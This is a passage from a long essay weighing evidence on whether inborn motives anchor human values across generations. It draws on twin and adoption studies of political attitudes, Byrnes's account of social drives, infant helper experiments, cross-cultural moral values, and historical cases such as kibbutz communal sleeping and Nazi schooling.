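If inborn dispositions work against what parents teach, their effect should grow once the parents stop teaching. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, looked for such a change in twins followed through childhood and adolescence, and in a separate sample of adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood. The influence of the shared environment, including what parents taught, grew much stronger between the ages of 9 and 17. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left their parents' home, and it stayed stable for the rest of adult life.

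Schwabe and colleagues report that an earlier study of conservatism in people aged 9 to 75 also found signs of genetic influence only after age 20. Kandler and colleagues cite a German study of left–right orientation that found more genetic influence in young adults than in adolescents.

These findings fit the idea that teenagers repeat their parents' politics and then, once they are free to, settle on views that suit their own temperaments. If so, much of what parents teach does not last. But temperaments differ, so young adults do not all converge on the same views.

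Other explanations are possible. Young adults choose their own friends and news sources, so genes may affect their attitudes mainly by influencing those choices. Identical twins may also stay in closer touch than fraternal twins after leaving home, which would keep their opinions similar and could be mistaken for a genetic effect. The adults and children were also different people, so some of the contrast could reflect differences between the samples or the times in which they grew up.

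Kandler and colleagues expected to find the same rise in genetic influence but did not. They studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, along with 435 other siblings and 2,016 parents. Including the other relatives let them separate influences that can't be separated using twins alone. For example, fraternal twins are no closer genetically than ordinary siblings, so if they are more alike, the cause must be something that only twins share, such as being the same age.

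The genetic share of the differences in authoritarianism was about the same in all three age groups. For social dominance it seemed to rise with age, but the increase was not statistically significant. Influences that only twins share had a negligible effect on authoritarianism at 15 but a significant one in the two older groups. Kandler and colleagues suggest this is because twins talk about politics more, with each other and with mutual friends, once they are old enough to vote.

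The study also found that parents passed on authoritarianism by non-genetic means, but found no such effect for social dominance. A further 17% of the differences in authoritarianism came from genes and upbringing pushing in the same direction, because parents with authoritarian leanings tend to pass those leanings on genetically and also raise their children in an authoritarian home. This overlap complicates the claim that inborn motives bypass teaching, since children inherit genes separately from what they are taught, but the teaching often reinforces the genes' effects.

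This is weak evidence against a genetic rise in early adulthood. Each age group had only about 400 to 580 families, and Kandler and colleagues acknowledge that the study had limited power to detect differences between them. The questionnaire had four questions for each attitude, with reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.50. Authoritarianism is also closer to a personality trait than opinions on particular policies are, so genes might affect it earlier. The rise that Hatemi and colleagues found remains plausible, but testing it requires a study that follows the same twins from their teens until well after they leave home.

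Neither result implies that parents' influence disappears. Kleppesto and colleagues measured authoritarianism, social dominance, trust, altruism and two styles of attachment in 708 pairs of Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71, who had left home some forty years earlier. Their best-fitting model included an effect of shared environment for only one of these six traits, authoritarianism.

Adoption studies provide a more direct test. If agencies did not match children to like-minded families, any resemblance between adopted children and their adoptive parents must come from the home. If biological children resemble their parents more closely than adopted children do, the difference indicates the effect of genes. Emily Willoughby and colleagues made this comparison in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (2021), using 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were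 over 30.

For most of the seven attitudes measured, parents influenced their children through both genes and upbringing. Genes had the largest effect on religiousness and social liberalism, while upbringing had the largest effect on political orientation and egalitarianism, according to the breakdown quoted in *Your political views are not your own* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Egalitarianism is roughly the opposite of social dominance, for which the German study found no effect of upbringing. The two studies differ in country, questionnaire and the children's ages, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

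This design does not depend on comparing two kinds of twins, so the main objection to twin studies does not apply to it. It provides the best single piece of evidence that what parents teach can last well into adulthood.

### Whether twin studies overestimate heritability

The main objection to twin studies is that they rely on the equal-environments assumption, which holds that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. Parents may dress identical twins alike, teachers may confuse them, and they may have more friends in common. If these experiences make their attitudes more similar, researchers using the twin method will count the extra similarity as genetic.

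If more similar treatment raises identical twins' correlation by 0.10, the formulas overestimate heritability by 20 percentage points and underestimate the shared environment's share by 10. For authoritarianism, true heritability would then be 36% rather than 56%, and the shared environment's true share would be 42% rather than 32%. So if twin studies exaggerate the effect of genes, they usually also understate the effect of the home.

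Newer methods avoid the assumption by using DNA. Family-based methods use the fact that each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. Sibling regression compares pairs of siblings, who share half their genes on average, though some pairs share slightly more and others slightly less. If genes affect a trait, the pairs that share more should be more alike. Relatedness disequilibrium regression accounts for the parents' genes and uses only the random differences in what the child inherited.

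In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a post on The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev compares heritability estimates from twin studies with those from two other methods. One team applied relatedness disequilibrium regression to 14 traits in Iceland, and another applied sibling regression to 14 traits in a 23andMe sample. Each method gave an average heritability of about 30%, while twin studies of the corresponding traits averaged 50–60%. Gusev concludes that twin studies give estimates roughly twice the true figure, and he attributes this to the equal-environments assumption.

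Both sides cite a whole-genome study by Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*. "Missing heritability" is the gap between the heritability researchers infer from relatives and the smaller amount they can find in DNA. Older DNA studies looked mostly at common genetic variants, so rare ones might have accounted for the gap. Wainschtein and colleagues examined about 40 million variants, rare and common, in 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They measured whether people who were slightly more alike genetically were also more alike in each of 34 traits.

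Heritability averaged 28%, ranging from 7.5% for number of children to 71% for height. Wainschtein and colleagues also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. The DNA-based estimates were, on average, 88% as large as the estimates from relatives.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* describes how both camps claimed victory. Hereditarians, who think genes explain most differences between people, point to the 88%. They had long said the missing heritability was in rare variants, and much of it turned out to be there. Nurturists, who give more weight to the environment, point to the 28%. They argue that the study found nearly all of the heritability because there was never much to find. The 88% does not vindicate twin studies, because the study's comparison of relatives did not use the twin method and produced estimates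 that averaged only about 60% of typical twin estimates.

Hereditarians reply that poor measurement pulled some of the estimates down. The Biobank's intelligence test was short, with a reliability of about 0.61, and correcting for that raises the heritability estimate for intelligence from 33% to about 55%. Haidt found the same problem in the twin study of moral foundations, and it could well affect attitudes, which researchers often measure with a handful of questions. But poor measurement can't explain why the estimates are also low for blood counts and other traits that laboratories measure well.

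Nurturists also have trouble explaining those traits. They can attribute inflated twin estimates for education to how people choose spouses and where they live, but people don't choose spouses by white blood cell count. Astral Codex Ten concludes that neither side has won and that no one has a good explanation for why the methods disagree. That conclusion fits the evidence better than Gusev's, although the agreement between the two family-based methods supports his.

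None of the 34 traits is a moral or political attitude. Most are physical, such as bone density, cholesterol and blood pressure. The traits closest to attitudes are educational qualifications, intelligence, neuroticism, smoking and number of children. The sibling study left out cognitive and behavioural traits. The dispute therefore gives reason only by analogy to suspect that twin estimates for attitudes are also too high.

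Education may be the best analogy for political views, since both vary with family and region. Gusev notes that whole-genome heritability estimates for education and intelligence fell from 48–61% to 32–34% after adjustments for ancestry and birthplace, while the estimate for height hardly changed. A sibling regression with about 80,000 pairs put the heritability of education at 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. In a DNA study of political views, the effect of growing up in a conservative county could easily look like an effect of genes.

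### How far children copy their parents

Whichever side is right about genes, children don't simply adopt their parents' values. If they did, siblings raised together would agree almost completely, since they have the same parents to copy. Hatemi's pooled averages imply a correlation of only 0.38 for fraternal twins. The shared environment would explain 38% of the measured differences in political attitudes if genes had no effect, 28% if twin-study estimates of heritability are twice the true figure, and 18% if those estimates are correct.

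Better questionnaires would raise these figures. The error-corrected correlations for fraternal twins in the 2016 German study were about 0.6 for both attitudes, so growing up together could in principle explain up to 60% of the real differences. But the shared environment also includes schools, neighbourhoods and mutual friends, so parents' own share is smaller. Even identical twins, who have the same parents and genes, differ noticeably, particularly on social dominance.

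Children copy their parents' attitudes only loosely, in part because they often don't know or don't accept what their parents think. PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* describes research co-authored by Hatemi that reached this conclusion, mainly with data from the 1970s, 1980s and 2000s. Children also influence their parents, according to the article, particularly in first-generation families. Some of the likeness between parents and children may therefore come from parents changing their minds.

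How much parents pass on also depends on the value. The evidence for lasting transmission is strongest for authoritarianism and political orientation, and weak or inconsistent for attitudes to inequality between groups. Kandler and colleagues suggest that relatives who depend on each other can't easily live with disagreements about obedience and convention, whereas views about how groups should rank matter mostly outside the home. If so, parents should pass on a doctrine about how to run a household more reliably than one about foreigners.

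A generation may copy the previous one closely even if children copy their own parents loosely. A teenager who rejects a parent's politics may take up those of a teacher, a preacher or a popular classmate, who also learned their values from others. In the models of iterated learning, a majority doctrine could persist when learners had many teachers, even if it went against their inborn leanings. Nearly all the families in these studies also lived in democracies where children met competing views. Correlations measure only how people differ, so they would not reveal a belief that every parent, school and newspaper taught, however faithfully children learned it.

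## From inherited differences to motives that everyone shares

Twin correlations can't reveal a motive that everyone inherits, just as they can't reveal a belief that every parent and school teaches. Heritability is the fraction of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, so a trait that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to it. The usual example is the number of legs, which has a heritability close to zero. Genes build legs, but most people with fewer than two have lost one to accident or disease. If genes gave everyone an equally strong urge to comfort a crying baby, the heritability of that urge would be zero too, however much it shaped people's values.

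Nor does high heritability keep a population's values in place. Suppose a person's score on some attitude is the average for that generation, plus a genetic deviation from the average, plus a deviation due to everything else. Then:

heritability = variance of genetic deviations ÷ (variance of genetic deviations + variance of other deviations)

The formula for heritability does not include the average, so the average can change by any amount while heritability stays the same. Gallup found that Americans' approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. The population's genes could not have changed much in that time. The twin studies that Hatemi and colleagues pooled cover much of the same period, and they found genetic influence on political attitudes in every decade.

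In the drift equation, the pull *a* acts on a generation's average. An attitude can be 40% heritable in a lineage where *a* is 0 and the average drifts without limit. It can also have no heritability when the pull is strong, because everyone has the same *g*.

### The same spread of temperaments in every generation

Twin results support the weaker claim that each generation gets roughly the same spread of temperaments as the last, whatever its elders believe. Even persecution would change the genes behind that spread only slowly. Animal breeders predict the shift in the offspring's average by multiplying the trait's heritability by the shift in the parents' average. Suppose gentleness is 40% heritable and a regime stops the gentlest 10% of people from having children. The remaining parents would average about 0.2 standard deviations harsher than the whole population, and their children about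 0.08 harsher. If twin studies overestimate heritability by a factor of two, the children's shift would be 0.04.

So people whose temperament is at odds with a harsh doctrine keep being born. If dispositions follow a bell curve, about 230 people in a town of 10,000 have a genetic inclination toward gentleness more than two standard deviations above average, and a town of that size would still have about that many after two centuries of harsh preaching.

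Byrnes, answering readers of his essay *Social drives 2*, describes how such people might come to differ from their neighbours. Even well into adulthood, people keep trying different ways of behaving. For example, introverts sometimes go out, and nice people are sometimes mean. People repeat whatever feels good, and over the years they settle into habits that suit their disposition. This would fit the uncertain finding that genetic influence on political attitudes appears once people leave home.

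However, a gentle person in a harsh society may still be harsh by the standards of an earlier one. At 40% heritability, someone whose genetic deviation is two standard deviations toward gentleness will have attitudes only about 1.26 standard deviations gentler than average, because genes account for only part of the spread in attitudes. If the doctrine has made the whole town two standard deviations harsher, this person is still 0.74 standard deviations harsher than the old average. They are moderate by the town's new standards but have not kept its old attitudes.

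Another 230 people, at the other end of the bell curve, lean just as strongly toward harshness and may enforce the doctrine with enthusiasm. Temperament also doesn't determine which creed a person adopts. Someone inclined to defend order and convention might defend the king in one century and a revolutionary party in the next. The spread of temperaments keeps people disagreeing, but it doesn't move the average in any particular direction. That would require most people to lean the same way.

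### How an inborn drive could become a value

Everyone can share a motive without feeling it equally strongly. Byrnes argues in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that the desire to be liked and admired is inborn, partly because he thinks it exists in every culture but varies a good deal between people in the same culture, and seems almost absent in some psychopaths. He takes this variation as evidence because nearly everyone picks up a learned habit that plainly works, such as scratching an itch with the fingernails, whereas people differ in inborn traits such as sensitivity to pain or hunger. He adds that children crave admiration very early, when it gains them nothing obvious, and that adults would be more pleased by a film star's secret good opinion than by an obscure official's, even if the official could do more for them.

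These are everyday observations, not experiments, and the argument from variation has exceptions. For example, people also differ in how much they love football, though nobody is born loving it. But if Byrnes is right, twin studies could detect differences in how strongly people want admiration but would miss the larger part of that desire, which people share.

His account of how such a drive turns into values begins with the hardwired steering system and the learning system, which starts with almost no knowledge. The steering system has crude senses of its own, so parts of the brainstem can react to simple patterns of shape and movement, such as a skittering spider or a human face, before the cortex has learned what these are. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that the detectors for faces, voices and other signs of people all feed a single signal, which means roughly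 "another person is here".

But people mostly care about things they had to learn. Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague he admires and feels ashamed. Genes can't contain the concept of an admired colleague, so something must connect that learned concept to an inborn reaction. Cognitive scientists call this a symbol grounding problem.

Byrnes's solution is a set of small learning circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular inborn reaction from the thoughts that accompany it. After a few encounters with spiders, the circuit that predicts alarm also responds to the word "spider", a web, or the corner of the basement where a spider appeared. Its prediction can set off the alarm by itself, which is why people shudder when somebody merely mentions a spider.

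Other people's feelings reach the steering system in a similar way. The thought of a man being punched in the stomach overlaps with the thought of being punched oneself, so it weakly activates the circuit that predicts a wince. Byrnes thinks the "another person is here" signal also turns attention away from one's own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that registers in that moment counts as the other person's. The steering system responds with pleasure or displeasure, depending on whether the brain has classed the other person as a friend or an enemy. The strength of the response depends on how important that person seems.

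Finally, the reward turns a learned idea into a desire. A child who comforts a friend feels relief when the crying stops, and comes to see comforting as good in itself. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that general principles, such as preventing the suffering of any sentient being, also appeal to people largely because of rewards like these. On this account, the reward comes from the genes, the concept of suffering is learned from experience, and the value forms when the two become linked.

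Byrnes sorts the rewards a person gets from this circuit into four kinds, based on how their brain has classified someone else and whether that other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person's mind is elsewhere | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

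Sympathy Reward is the natural candidate for an anchor, since another person's pain is unpleasant whatever the local culture teaches about it. Approval Reward applies more widely. It makes praise pleasant and blame painful, and because a learned prediction can trigger it, imagining a friend's admiration gives a faint version of the same pleasure. Byrnes guesses that an ordinary person may imagine others' reactions 10,000 times a day, and he identifies the pleasure of imagined approval with pride. This would explain why people follow a rule when nobody is watching.

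It would also explain which desires people accept as truly theirs. Someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone, and whose friends admire walkers, will tend to see walking as an expression of character and reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, the same person would probably see it the other way round. The inborn likings are the same in both cases, but which one the person endorses and uses willpower to support depends on the friends.

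### How well supported the account is

Byrnes says he is less confident about the particular social circuits than about the general division of the brain, and he calls the circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the neurons that would mark a person as friend or enemy. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, describes it as "far from validated in its details".

Asterisk points to some support from mice. In 2023 Fei Chen's team reported that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the cell types in a mouse's brain, as one would expect if most species-specific instructions had evolved there and the cortex were a general learner. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company, so at least one mammal has an inborn social drive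 roughly where this account predicts. Neither result shows that people have a circuit for compassion. But feeling what another animal feels seems to be old. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* reports that many species do it and that it evolved along with parental care and group living.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has proposed that empathy needed no special circuit, because a brain that has learned to predict its own rewards will apply the same predictions to similar situations, including someone else's pain. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that being in pain and seeing someone else in pain are not very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta. A learning brain should soon find out that a neighbour's broken leg causes it no pain of its own. If people still wince at the sight, something must keep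 reinforcing that reaction, and Byrnes thinks it must be an inborn reward.

Their disagreement affects how strong the anchor is more than whether it exists. If Millidge is right, each child still develops empathy without being taught it by the previous generation. But empathy would be a by-product of imprecise learning, and a person with enough experience or motivation might learn to stop feeling it.

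### Infants who reach for the helper

If concern for others is inborn, it should appear before a child can have learned a doctrine. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported apparent evidence of this. Infants aged 6 and 10 months watched a character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A second character pushed the climber up, and a third pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, all 12 of the younger infants and 14 of the 16 older ones reached for the helper. In further tests, infants chose the helper over a neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, which suggested that they liked helping and disliked hindering.

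*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed a simpler explanation. The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and infants may just have liked whichever character was associated with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, responded by testing the bouncing against a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze. The infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked toward its goal, which the bouncing explanation does not predict.

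Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing the effect. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice tried to repeat a related experiment in which one puppet helps another open a box. In the original, 75% of 9-month-olds had chosen the helper, but neither attempt confirmed the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill experiment using animated video, with detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of the 32 infants reached for the helper.

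In the largest test, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents used the same procedure. They tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and got usable results from 567. Of these, 49% preferred the helper, which is what chance would produce. A sample half that size would almost always reveal a preference of 64%, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the failure to find one.

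The 64% figure comes from *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis of 181 published and unpublished results from 4,036 infants. It covers many kinds of scene, and the estimate's margin of error runs from 61% to 68%. If every infant either recognised and chose the kinder character or guessed, 64% would mean that 28% of infants recognised it, compared with 86% in the 2007 experiment.

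The meta-analysis found smaller effects in larger studies. This often happens when small studies are published only if they find an effect, but a check for such publication bias found none. Large studies may also use different methods from small ones, and the size of the effect did depend on whether infants saw a live show or a film. Infants probably do have a modest preference for kind characters in some settings, but the hill experiment that made the idea famous is now poor evidence for it.

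Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, got a positive result with a different scene, in which one puppet drops a ball and another either returns it or takes it away. They tested 141 infants over video calls. When the puppets behaved consistently, infants looked more at the helper. When the puppets acted out of character once after four consistent acts, infants preferred the more helpful one in one planned analysis but not in the others. When the exception came first, infants showed no sign of a preference. Parents and siblings are also inconsistent, so a preference this fragile could guide an infant only loosely in ordinary life. Woo and colleagues note that infants of 15 to 18 months coped with inconsistent characters in earlier work, but infants that age have also had much more time to learn.

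Even a robust preference for helpers would not show that infants have an inborn moral motive. A 6-month-old has been fed and comforted for half a year, which is ample time to learn that helpful people are worth having around. Some studies have found that 3-month-olds look longer at helpers, but they have had time to learn this too, though less of it. And an infant who reaches for the helper may want a useful companion rather than want to help, and only a wish to help would oppose a doctrine of indifference.

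### The same virtues in sixty societies

Another way to look for shared motives is to ask whether the same moral values turn up everywhere. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to be culturally distinct and spread across the world, for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting what others already possess. They found 962 passages in which the people described had judged such behaviour good or bad, and in all but one those people judged it good. The exception came from the Chuuk islands of Micronesia, where openly stealing from others could earn a man admiration because it showed he was not afraid of them.

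This is strong evidence against the idea that societies can value anything, at least in everyday cooperation. It is weaker evidence that all 60 societies held all seven values, because many of the descriptions did not mention every behaviour. The study also didn't measure how societies rank these values when they conflict, or which people they apply them to, so a society that praises fairness among its own members and enslaves its neighbours would count as confirming the pattern.

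The larger dispute is over the cause. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?* (2008), argues that people could arrive at similar rules without any inborn morality. A group can't last unless it stops its members from killing and robbing each other, so the groups that survive to be studied all have rules against it. Parents everywhere punish, comfort and withdraw affection, which teaches children to attach ordinary emotions, such as fear and sadness, to breaking the rules. Prinz accepts that these emotions are inborn but denies that they evolved to make people moral. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the general point with hunters, who everywhere throw their spears pointed end first, though nobody supposes that there is a gene for it.

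Curry and his colleagues can't rule this out, and their theory doesn't require them to. It describes morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to the problems of cooperation, without specifying how much is biological. Defenders of inborn morality can reply that Prinz's explanation works best for rules that keep a group together, and less well for pity towards a stranger who can never return the favour. But that kind of pity is not among the seven behaviours, and societies have varied enormously in how much they encouraged it.

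For value drift, whether a motive counts as "moral" matters less than whether it pulls values back. Shared problems would also pull values back, and they do not depend on the previous generation's teaching. A village that stopped returning favours would go hungry after a bad hunt, whatever its elders had taught. Similarly, in Perfors and Navarro's experiment, where a chain of learners ended depended on the arrangement of the squares as well as the learners' expectations. But unlike an inborn motive, which stays the same until the genes change, the pressure of a shared problem disappears when the problem does. If people can buy food and insurance from strangers, returning favours among neighbours may weaken with nothing to restore it.

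A middle position is that evolution gave people a capacity for having norms but left the content of those norms open. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes this capacity as a tendency to detect local rules, follow them, and punish people who don't. Such a capacity would be universal and inborn, but it would not pull people back toward any particular rules, because it favours none.

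### A drive for approval can spread a bad doctrine

Approval Reward works much like this open-ended capacity. Byrnes's examples of what people do to win their friends' admiration include being honest, ruthless, clean or dishevelled, and wearing a halter top. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is one way norms get passed on.

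The approval that matters to children often comes from people other than their parents. Byrnes says 13-year-olds tend to find 40-year-olds embarrassing and 17-year-olds impressive, so they copy the 17-year-olds' norms. Values can therefore bypass the family, and fashions can spread quickly. He also expects people to care about some things only because others do, with unpredictable results. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes a debate between an optimist and a pessimist, in which the optimist calls uncoordinated human culture "more of a random walk". The drift equation gives a random walk when *a* is 0.

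The same drive can make people enforce norms that do them no good. A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that the drive could not have started this practice, because punishing a liar impresses others only if they already know that people who value honesty punish liars. Byrnes answered with a two-step process. First, everyone learns from many ordinary quarrels that people get angry at what they think is bad. For example, Alice wants pizza and gets angry at her sister Beth, who is making her evening worse by arguing for sushi. After that, people can enforce a norm about anything to impress someone who holds it. Carol mocks Ella for wearing tight jeans because she wants to impress Doris, who admires baggy ones.

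A small extension of the drift equation shows how the two drives compete. Suppose sympathy makes it uncomfortable to hold a value far from *g*, and the wish for approval makes it uncomfortable to hold one far from *m*, the community's current average. Each person settles on the value *x* that makes the total discomfort smallest:

total discomfort = *s*(*x* − *g*)² + *p*(*x* − *m*)²

Let *s* be the strength of sympathy and *p* the strength of the wish for approval. The best compromise is *x* = (*sg* + *pm*) ÷ (*s* + *p*). This is the drift equation without its noise, with a pull of *a* = *s* ÷ (*s* + *p*). If approval matters four times as much as sympathy, the pull is 0.2 and a departure from *g* halves in about three generations. If approval matters 19 times as much, perhaps because the community punishes dissent, the pull is 0.05 and halving takes between 13 and 14 generations. Strengthening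 the wish for approval therefore weakens the anchor, even though both drives are inborn.

The formula treats the two drives as independent, but Byrnes gives reasons to think they aren't. A person might become a proud wine expert because friends they admire love wine. Someone who loves the taste may also come to admire people who know about wine and want to be like them. Similarly, a person who is easily moved by suffering may come to admire kind people and seek their good opinion, even in a community that mostly honours toughness. Admiration would then strengthen sympathy rather than compete with it.

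Approval may also help keep people from looking away when a friend's suffering makes them uncomfortable. Byrnes finds it puzzling that they don't always look away, and part of his explanation is that they enjoy seeing themselves as compassionate, because others admire compassion. He thinks this admiration is widespread, since everyone learns from experience that compassionate friends are good to have. If a community stops admiring compassion, its members lose one of their reasons not to look away.

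### Inborn hostility and the love of rank

If Byrnes is right, the lower row of the table is as inborn as the upper one. He suspects that two groups of neurons, one for "friend" and one for "enemy", suppress each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. Feelings toward someone could then vary smoothly in strength but still change in kind at the point where the person crosses from "friend" to "enemy" and their pain becomes satisfying instead of unpleasant. In the formula, *s* turns negative for anyone on the "enemy" side of that point, and *a* turns negative with it. An inborn drive would then push each generation further from *g* than the one before.

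Byrnes's examples are personal quarrels, and his theory does not yet explain in detail how the brain updates its classification of a person. The switch would have to work on whole groups to support a doctrine about foreigners or heretics. Experiments suggest that people need very little reason to take sides. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys that they had been grouped by something trivial, such as which of two painters they preferred, and had them divide money between other boys whose names they did not know. Most favoured their own group, and many even gave it less than they could have in order to widen its lead over the other. This does not show that people are born taking sides, since schoolboys have already learned about teams, and favouritism over small sums is much milder than hatred.

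*Not Like Me = Bad* (Hamlin and colleagues, 2013) tested for the same tendency in infants. Infants of 9 and 14 months chose between two foods, then saw one puppet that shared their taste and another that did not. They preferred characters who helped the similar puppet, but also characters who harmed the dissimilar one. The experiment used the same general method as the work on helpers and deserves the same caution, but anyone who accepts that work as evidence of inborn kindness should also accept this experiment as evidence of inborn partiality.

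People also want rank, which they can get through prestige or dominance. Prestige comes from being liked and admired, and Byrnes traces the wish for it to Approval Reward. Dominance comes from being feared, and he tentatively proposes a separate inborn drive for it. The wish for prestige can support almost any value that a community honours. The wish to be feared favours a narrower set of values, because it makes threats and cruelty rewarding to people who are good at them. It also gives a ruler a reason to maintain a harsh doctrine after others have tired of it. Such a ruler would benefit from bravery and deference to superiors, two of the seven behaviours that Curry and his colleagues found praised around the world.

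## How firmly inborn motives have held human values in place

Founders and rulers have sometimes tried to remake the values of a whole population, and their attempts give a rough test of how strongly inborn motives anchor human values. If the anchor is strong, the new values should fade within a few generations after the pressure to adopt them ends. The test is rough because other things usually change when the pressure ends. A new government brings new schools, laws and incentives, which can undo the new values even if inborn motives have little effect.

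### Children's houses on the kibbutz

A kibbutz is an Israeli cooperative community, usually of 400 to 900 people, that provides its members with housing, food and schooling in return for their work. The founders were young socialists and Zionists, mostly from Eastern Europe. They wanted to end fathers' absolute authority and women's economic dependence on men, and to raise children who were loyal to the group. Children therefore lived with others their own age in a children's house. They spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents, who then took them back and put them to bed.

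*"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) describes how two watchwomen looked after every child under 12 on the kibbutz at night, making rounds and listening over intercoms. A new pair took over each week, so the woman who came to a crying baby might be a near-stranger. Anthropologists who surveyed 183 societies worldwide found none in which infants slept away from their parents.

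By the early 1990s, only 3 of 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping for children. The last to give it up was Baram, where 80 children moved into their parents' homes after what the Jewish news agency JTA called a stormy debate. Mothers led the campaign for the change, and members of each kibbutz settled the question by debate, without any government forcing them. In a study of 40 kibbutz fathers, *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood*, only seven preferred communal sleeping, and all seven were over 50.

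*Balancing the family and the collective in raising children* (Aviezer, Sagi and Van IJzendoorn, 2002) concludes that communal sleeping for kibbutz children was "predestined" to end because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children. Its best evidence comes from *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994), which observed 48 infants in a standard test of how a child responds when its mother leaves the room and comes back. Of the infants who slept in children's houses, 48% seemed securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of those who slept at home. The two groups were similar in temperament, in how they played with their mothers and in the quality of their daytime care, so the sleeping arrangement is the most likely cause. However, the groups were small, and the kibbutzim that kept communal sleeping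 were also more traditional in other ways.

Infants had no say in the decision, however, and their parents had other reasons to want a change. In the early years, the children's house was often the only brick building on the kibbutz, and the adults lived in tents on rationed food. Parents gave up less by leaving a child there than they did later, when they had comfortable flats. Younger members were also less committed to the ideology, and many women who were frustrated with the jobs open to them put their energy into motherhood. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported that young parents at Kibbutz Huqoq were demanding to have their children live at home, and linked the demand to affluence and to capitalist values spread by television. The kibbutz assembly agreed, provided that the flats were made larger first.

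Affluence can't be the whole explanation, because members had doubts long before they were rich. Some kibbutz children's books of the 1940s and 1950s, which *Discontent from Within* analyses, already criticised the sidelining of the family. The move home also continued through the 1980s, when many kibbutzim were in serious financial trouble and had to borrow heavily to enlarge members' homes.

Parents also took back only part of what they had given up. After the change, babies still entered the infant house at about three months, when their mothers returned to part-time work, and from their second year professional caregivers still looked after them during the day. Many societies share the daytime care of small children, but apparently no other society had separated infants from their parents every night. So the kibbutz gave up the practice that fell outside the ordinary human range and kept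 its distinctive daytime care, much as zebra finches shorten only the syllables that are too long.

The most plausible explanation is that parents always had an inborn wish to be near their young children, and that communal sleeping ended once poverty and ideology no longer outweighed it. The kibbutz founders had chosen this life, and those who found it hardest could leave. Their grandchildren were born into it and probably had more ordinary temperaments. On this reading, the correction took two or three generations. But kibbutz members could see how other Israeli families lived, and a community cut off from any alternative might have taken longer.

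### Germans who went to school under the Nazis

The Nazi government rebuilt the school curriculum around race and required children to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in national surveys from 1996 and 2006, which covered about 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities. They classed respondents as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

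About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after and almost three times the share among those born after 1950. After adjustment for education and other personal characteristics, the share in the 1930s group was still 5.8 percentage points higher than among everyone else, of whom 3.6% were committed antisemites. The oldest of the 1930s group were only 15 when the regime fell. People born in the 1920s also had unusually negative views of Jews on average, but the men among them were no more likely than usual to be extremists. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the young fanatics had volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

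The effect was largest in places that had voted for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. These Germans also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat as children, but any bitterness this caused would not easily explain that pattern. The number of radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members in a town made no detectable difference. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute the effect to schools and youth groups, which reached children everywhere and were most persuasive where they confirmed what adults already believed.

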